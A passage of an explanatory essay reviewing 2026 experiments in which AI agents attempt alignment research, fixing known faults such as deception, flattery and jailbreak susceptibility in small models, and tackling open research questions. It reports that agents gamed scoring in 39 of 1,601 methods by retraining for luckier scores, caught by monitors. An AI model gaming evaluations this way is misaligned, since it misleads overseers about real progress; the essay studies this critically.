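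Funders could limit the damage by revising the safety case often and reserving some money for research outside it. A company that writes its own safety case also has a reason to focus on the dangers it already knows how to measure, so outsiders should help decide which dangers it covers.

### AI systems that repair known faults

The deadline would matter less if AI systems could do safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from a research programme at Anthropic. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

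Five AI agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raised a model's result from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half of the gap to 100%. The team combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, so an agent gained little by doing well on only one. A method that closed 80%, 40% and 10% of three gaps would score 32%, although the ordinary average is 43%, and a method that failed to improve the result on one test would score zero overall.

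For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

The comparison with people is much less impressive than it sounds. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and improve it. The agents' figure was the best score among about 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points each, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

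The repairs may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The team's check for lost abilities let these methods through because its samples were so small that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The team also caught the agents cheating with 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the count leaves out any cheating the monitors missed.

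In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This is an encouraging small step, but the capability gap between the two models was tiny compared with the one that worries Karnofsky.

The experiment measured whether known faults became rarer on tests that people had already chosen and inspected by hand. People still had to decide which faults mattered and whether a better score on a deception test meant a more honest model. A fault that nobody has noticed has no test, so the agents would have had no score to improve. Another version of the paper has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably".

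*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) addresses research that has no such tests. People may approve work that contains errors they cannot see, and AI systems that learn from that approval may repeat the errors systematically. Correct results can also lead to a wrong conclusion, for example if researchers measure three monitors accurately but wrongly assume that the monitors miss different attacks.

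### AI systems with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research for which no score existed. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote the papers grade the results. One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the characters that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing power for experiments.

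The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

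The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This might mean AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

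Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and after spending months on their own answers, they might have undervalued a different approach. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. Grading by the original authors is far better informed than ordinary peer review, but it takes experts days per paper, so nobody could use it on hundreds of papers a week. It also measures whether an answer deserves publication, not whether the question matters for safety.

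The same AI model did well in Anthropic's experiment and badly in Kirgis's test, most likely because the feedback differed. With a score after every half-hour of training, an agent in Anthropic's experiment could try many methods and lose little time on a poor one. Chen's team even found that starting from a human researcher's idea did not help. In Kirgis's test, the agent had no score to show that five hours of exploration was too little. Automation is therefore likely to speed up measurable safety research first and conceptual research last, although outsiders most need help with conceptual research. Chen's team paid about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those prices, funders may soon receive far more safety research than anyone has time to judge.
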